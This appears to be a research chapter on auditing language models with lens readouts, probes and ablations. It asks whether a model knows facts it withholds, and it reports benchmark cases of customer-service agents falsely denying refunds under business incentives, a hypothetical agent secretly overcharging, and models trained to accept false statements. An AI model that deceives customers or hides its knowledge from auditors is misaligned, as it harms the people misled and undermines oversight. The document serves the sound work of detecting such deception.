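Suppose an agent is editing a company's billing program, and the J-lens lists "secretly" and "hidden" at the start of the agent's reply. An auditor suspects that the agent intends to overcharge customers. The auditor needs several steps to get from the list to that claim, and each step allows a somewhat stronger statement.

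1. Write down the suspected goal and the other explanations before collecting more data. Here, the program may contain hidden fields, the model may suspect a test, or it may have read a lot about billing fraud. Fix the words, layers and token positions as well, since trying several word lists and keeping the best will exaggerate the result.

2. Count the words on new billing tasks, on unrelated coding tasks and in a control model. If they appear on 40 of 50 billing tasks and 2 of 50 others, the auditor can write that the readout is specific to billing. If they appear on 35 of the others, the investigation can stop.

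3. Compare prompts that differ in only one respect. One version might have no hidden fields, while another asks the model to detect overcharging. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a helpful design of this kind. It pairs the record of a customer who is entitled to something with a matched record of one who isn't, and presents the entitled record under both an honest and a deceptive framing. A lens score for "yes" minus "no" then shows whether the activations still distinguish the two customers under the deceptive framing, and whether the score drops between the question and the false answer. If the billing words follow overcharging and not the topic, the auditor can write that the activations carry information about overcharging.

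4. Remove the directions for those words and count overcharged invoices, not suspicious words. Compare this with removing the same number of unrelated directions, and with blocking the words in the output while leaving the activations alone. If only the first intervention reduces overcharging, and the model can still write correct billing code, the auditor can write that the model uses this information when it overcharges.

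5. Change what would serve the suspected goal. If the agent wants to increase the company's revenue, it should stop overcharging when higher bills would drive customers away, and look for another way to raise revenue. If it has only learned to inflate invoices, it will probably carry on. Write down the prediction first, and check whether the intervention from the previous step changes the new behaviour too. Success here would justify writing that the model pursues revenue by deceptive means in the situations tested.

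6. Run a planted-answer test of the whole procedure, using organisms with and without a hidden billing goal. Include goals that depend on a trigger, such as the type of customer, and test with and without it. The rates of misses and false alarms belong in the report next to the claim.

Few auditors will finish all six steps before someone has to decide whether to use the model. A company can reasonably keep an agent away from its billing system after the second step, because suspicion is enough to justify a minor precaution. An auditor who has to explain that decision should report that the words appeared far more often on billing tasks than on others, and that nobody yet knows why.

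## Judging evidence that a model knows what it does not say

Suppose a model reviews a contract that contains an illegal clause and replies that the contract looks fine. An auditor wants to know whether the model knew the clause was illegal. The model's activations may look the same as they would for a lawful contract. They may encode the illegality even though the review doesn't depend on it. The model may represent the illegality in a form that affects the review, for example by making the wording more cautious, but that it can't put into words. Or the model could have named the problem if asked, but left it out.

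The reply is the same in all four situations, but other tests can tell some of them apart:

| Situation | Gradient of the verdict along the information's direction | Probe for illegal clauses | Removing the information | Asking "Is any clause illegal?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No such direction exists | No better than chance on new contracts | No specific effect | A guess |
| Present but unused | Zero | Accurate | Review stays the same | Often right, because the question may bring the information into use |
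| Used but not reportable | Usually nonzero, unless the output has levelled off | Accurate, if it reads the right layer | Review changes | Wrong, or a sincere "no" |
| Reportable but withheld | Zero or nonzero | Accurate | Review often stays the same | Right when nothing is at stake, perhaps wrong otherwise |

"Reportable" here matches what Molinari and Bettineschi call verbalizable information, which a model doesn't output but could if asked. A model can withhold information without a motive, for example when nobody asked about it.

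Removing information from a model is a poor way to test whether the model is withholding it. Suppose a model detects an illegal clause in a contract but says the contract looks fine. It will say the same thing after the information about the clause is removed, so an auditor may conclude that the model wasn't using that information. To get the model to mention the clause, the auditor would have to remove whatever is stopping it from doing so.

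Asking the model directly has a different weakness, because the question is a new prompt. If the model identifies the illegal clause in a fresh conversation, it can recognise such clauses, but it may not have recognised this one during the review.

### The reportable share of a concept

The earlier swaps of sports and other items showed that the part of a concept's activation that J-lens vectors can reproduce has most of the influence on what a model names, although it holds only 6% to 7% of the variance. Variance is proportional to squared length, so this part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

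Swapping the J-lens part succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest succeeded in 5%. Gurnee and colleagues found that this 5% effect disappeared when they held the J-lens part at its original value. Swapping plain J-lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials.

The J-lens vectors are derived from effects on words, so they have an advantage in any test where the model names a concept. A fairer test used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, where the answer is a different word from the concept being swapped. The researchers estimated each intermediate concept's activation from other prompts that implied it. The J-lens part of this activation accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the J-lens part was held fixed.

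The large remainder may include spelling, grammar and loosely related ideas, so it isn't necessarily hidden knowledge. Its share of the variance also doesn't measure how many facts it contains. But a probe can use all of it, so a probe and a lens can disagree without either being faulty.

### Using information without naming it

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model's output can fit a property of a text even when the property's name never appears in the lens. In one example, they asked the model to continue a passage set in the past. It produced a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared while it read the same passage.

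They repeated this with line length, using 11 passages broken into lines of roughly equal width. They also tried to change the answer by swapping the lens's numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | Same place |
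| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The model needed the length for all three tasks, but the lens showed it only when the model had to state the number or reason with it.

A lens can also show a concept that the model doesn't depend on for the task at hand. On eight passages whose text never named the language it was in, the lens listed the language about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in it. But with the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

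In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that, like these unaffected tasks, it bypasses the directions the lens reads.

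A blank readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lens lists the relevant word for 60% of models that have the information and 5% of models that lack it. Finding the word multiplies the odds that a model has the information by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. Not finding it multiplies the odds that the model lacks the information by only 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. For information such as line length, which the lens almost never lists during ordinary writing, a blank readout hardly changes the odds.

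### Agents that deny a refund

To show that a model withheld a fact, researchers first have to show that it knew it. The benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tests this by giving a customer-service model the company's policy and a customer's record, then asking it directly what the customer is entitled to, with no customer present and nothing at stake. If the model answers correctly, the researchers give it a business reason to deny the claim and check for false statements. The company owes the customer something in 64 of the benchmark's 112 cases.

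The researchers tested 18 models. With the incentive but no instruction to lie, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in just over half of the scored conversations, and GPT-5.5 made none. Without the incentive, all the reported rates were about 2% or less.

This is good behavioural evidence of withholding, although the first question covers only the entitlement. A model can pass it and then invent a fee that wasn't in the question. In 15 models with saved conversations, about a third of the lies told under the incentive occurred in conversations where the model disclosed the owed option at some point. Leaving those out lowers the overall rate of lying from 21.9% to 14.7%.

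The researchers then used the J-lens to look for the entitlement while a model was lying. They gave Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.1 8B the matched customer records described earlier, as 16 pairs of short yes-or-no scenarios separate from the benchmark. The deceptive instructions told the model to deny eligibility. The researchers averaged the lens's "yes" minus "no" score over layers from about 50% to 90% of the way through the model.

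At the end of the question, the score for an entitled customer was similar under honest and deceptive instructions. At the first word of the answer, it was lower under deceptive instructions in both models. Qwen's score also differed between entitled and unentitled customers at the question, even under deceptive instructions, and then dropped sharply before the lie. Llama showed no such clear pattern before the answer.

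The lower score at the answer is weak evidence of anything hidden, because the lens detects words the model is about to output, and here the model is about to output "no". Qwen's score at the question is more informative, but the prompt includes the customer's record, so the model may just be carrying forward information from that record.

The instruction to deny eligibility is also a problem because the model can follow it by saying "no" to every customer, without using the information about who is entitled. That information could therefore be present but unused. The researchers could instead tell the model to give the opposite of the true answer. It would then have to say "no" to entitled customers and "yes" to the others, which it can't do reliably without using that information. Removing the information should then leave the model guessing.

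### False premises in Minerva-7B

Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, repeated falsehoods without any instruction to deceive. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà took 25 facts and presented a false version of each in five ways. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model made one to four errors in 25, depending on the wording. When the falsehood was only an assumption in a question about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", it made 18 errors.

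That produced 29 wrong answers out of 125. For each one, Davide and Collovà checked whether the true word, such as "Paris", ranked in a lens's top ten at any layer from 19 to 29 of the model's 32. It did in 25 cases with the J-lens and 21 with the logit lens. They call these prompts "suppressed", meaning that the model had the truth internally but gave the falsehood.

The difference between the lenses comes from four prompts, all favouring the J-lens. If neither lens were better, all four would favour the same lens one time in eight. On these prompts, the true word ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. A cut-off of 25 instead of 10 would have removed the J-lens's lead.

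The 25 detections could also come from association. A prompt about the capital of France may put "Paris" in the lens whether or not the model has registered a mistake about London. Mentioning a concept can be enough to make it appear there. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they gave no instruction.

The right name may also appear in a lens only as one of several competing answers. On a question about the Mona Lisa, Minerva's J-lens listed several painters as early as 16% of the way through the model. This fits Yan and colleagues' description of the J-lens as an expectation over outputs that the model may go on to produce. If "Leonardo" ranks no higher than other Renaissance painters, its presence doesn't show that the model knows who painted the picture. Davide and Collovà don't report how often a plausible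 but wrong name made the top ten, so the lenses' false-alarm rate is unknown.

Minerva usually gave the right name when prompted for it, which is the better evidence that it knows these facts and shows that it could report them. It is less clear whether the model suppressed them, since answering a question about a city's population doesn't require naming the city's country.

As noted earlier, removing the false word's direction corrected 11 answers, and removing a random direction corrected none. Two human annotators, who didn't know which direction had been removed in each run, confirmed this and found that three answers got worse. This shows that the error depends on the false word's direction, but not that the model already represented the true answer. With "London" weakened throughout the prompt, the model may in effect read a question about the capital of France and recall Paris for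 the first time. One could test this by also removing the direction for "Paris", but only while the model reads the prompt. If the answer still named Paris, the correction wouldn't depend on an earlier representation of Paris.

A second experiment shows how much the results depend on the word list. Davide and Collovà wrote 124 pairs of prompts, each with a risky prompt and a harmless one. In one pair, the user asks the model to confirm that 1 + 3 is five in the risky prompt and four in the harmless one. The model complied with both prompts in 59 pairs and cautiously refused both in another 20, so its behaviour did not distinguish the two prompts in 79 of the 124 pairs.

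They then compared the highest lens score among words of agreement, such as "right" and "true", with the highest among words of caution, such as "wrong" and "false". Of the 12 categories of risk, only two showed more caution on the risky prompts after correction for multiple tests: going along with a user's mistakes and disclosing confidential material. The category for deception and manipulation showed almost no difference. That category had ten pairs and a hand-picked word list, so the result could mean that the model doesn't distinguish the prompts, that the list missed the words that would show a difference, or that the sample was too small.

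### Models trained to accept false statements

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to build a model that treats any statement between special tags in its prompt as true. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that take a false fact for granted, putting that fact between the tags before each document, and tested it on facts not in the training data. To see whether the model still marked the statements as false internally, they used the count of falsity words described earlier, which covers 15 English and 35 Chinese words.

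These are the average counts at the end of the tagged statement, over layers 16 to 28:

| Model | Statement | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained to accept tagged statements | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged statements | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |

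The true statements serve as a control, showing that the original model's count depends on whether a statement is false, and not just on the tags or the presence of a factual claim. To check whether training had changed the activations so much that a lens fitted to the original model could no longer read them, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model. The counts for true and false statements still differed by no more than 0.004.

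A new lens can't rule out that the model still distinguishes true from false in a form it no longer puts into words, much as it can track line length without the number appearing. The J-lens shows what a model is disposed to say, and the training discouraged the model from expressing doubt about tagged statements. The model might also express doubt with words such as "fictional" or "hypothetical", which are not among the 15 English words.

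There is some evidence that training reduced the vocabulary of falsehood more generally, although it was supposed to change only how the model treats tagged statements. On a separate set of untagged false statements in the system prompt, the original model's count was 1.74 and the trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34.

Sutradhar and Roger compared the readout with behaviour by telling the models twice that a statement was wrong, in four conversations for each of 80 false facts. The original model kept asserting the falsehood in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. So the trained model stopped asserting the falsehood more than half the time, although its lens readout had shown almost no sign of doubt beforehand.

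The count of falsity words also barely predicted which facts the trained model would defend, with a correlation of 0.03. This may be partly because nearly all its counts were close to zero, so they varied little. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the model defended its statements in 55% of conversations and the correlation was −0.37, meaning it tended to give up statements with more falsity words more readily. But that round penalised any mention of the tags or the prompt as a source. The researchers acknowledge that this could have taught the model not to reveal where a statement came from without making it believe the statement.

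### When a probe reads what the model ignores

Someone who distrusts a blank lens readout may turn to a probe and make the opposite error of assuming that the model uses whatever information the probe can read. Davide and Collovà trained a probe to tell false premises from true ones, using 640 prompts about 64 other facts. It was 77% accurate at layer 10 but only about 61% accurate across layers 19 to 29. It also raised false alarms on four or five of 20 prompts with true premises, depending on the layer.

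Removing the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29 changed only three of Minerva's 25 suppressed answers and corrected none. Davide and Collovà conclude that information can be easy to read from a model without controlling the model's output. That is true in general, but this experiment supports it only weakly, because the probe worked best at layer 10 and the model could have used the information before layer 19, where the intervention began.

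The test also measured the wrong effect. If the direction marks a premise as false, removing the direction should make the model less likely to detect the falsehood, so there is no reason to expect more correct answers. A better test would remove the direction on the 96 prompts where Minerva did not accept the false premise and count the new errors.

Even a perfectly accurate probe can give a misleading result. Suppose a model stores a fact twice, so that its activation is (3, 3), and its output is simply the second entry. Here are two probes that read the fact without error:

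| Probe's direction | Activation after removing it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3, unchanged |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

An auditor using the first probe would conclude that the model ignores the fact, while an auditor using the second would conclude that the model uses it. The gradient of the output, (0, 1), leads to the same disagreement because it is zero along the first direction and nonzero along the second. The first auditor can catch the mistake by training a new probe after the removal. The new probe would still recover the fact from the second entry, showing that the removal was incomplete.

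### Combining a probe with an intervention

The two tests together narrow down the possibilities:

| Probe on new texts | Removing its direction | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Changes the answer as predicted, unlike control directions | The model uses the information, whether or not it can report it |
| Accurate | Changes nothing | The information is unused, withheld, stored in a second copy, or used in an earlier layer |
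| No better than chance | Changes the answer | The direction matters, but nothing shows that it carries this information |
| No better than chance | Changes nothing | The information is absent, or in a form that this probe can't read |

The combination is most useful when the probe is accurate and the answer changes as predicted. A neutral question can then help show whether the model can report the information. If it doesn't, the auditor should try several wordings before calling the information unreportable, because a model that fails to answer one wording may answer another.

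The result is harder to interpret when a probe accurately detects a fact but removing that information doesn't change the model's output. New probes can reveal a second copy of the information, and repeating the removal in earlier layers can show whether the model used it there. Neither step distinguishes information the model doesn't use from information it withholds, because its answer may omit the fact in both cases.

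For the contract, it may help for the auditor to request one review for the landlord and another for the tenant, with the same illegal clause in both. If the model warns the tenant but tells the landlord's side that everything is fine, it can recognise that the clause is illegal, and whether it says so depends on whom it is working for. A probe could then check whether the activations still encode the illegality during the landlord's review. If the model says nothing to either side, the auditor still can't tell whether it ignored the illegality or withheld it from both.
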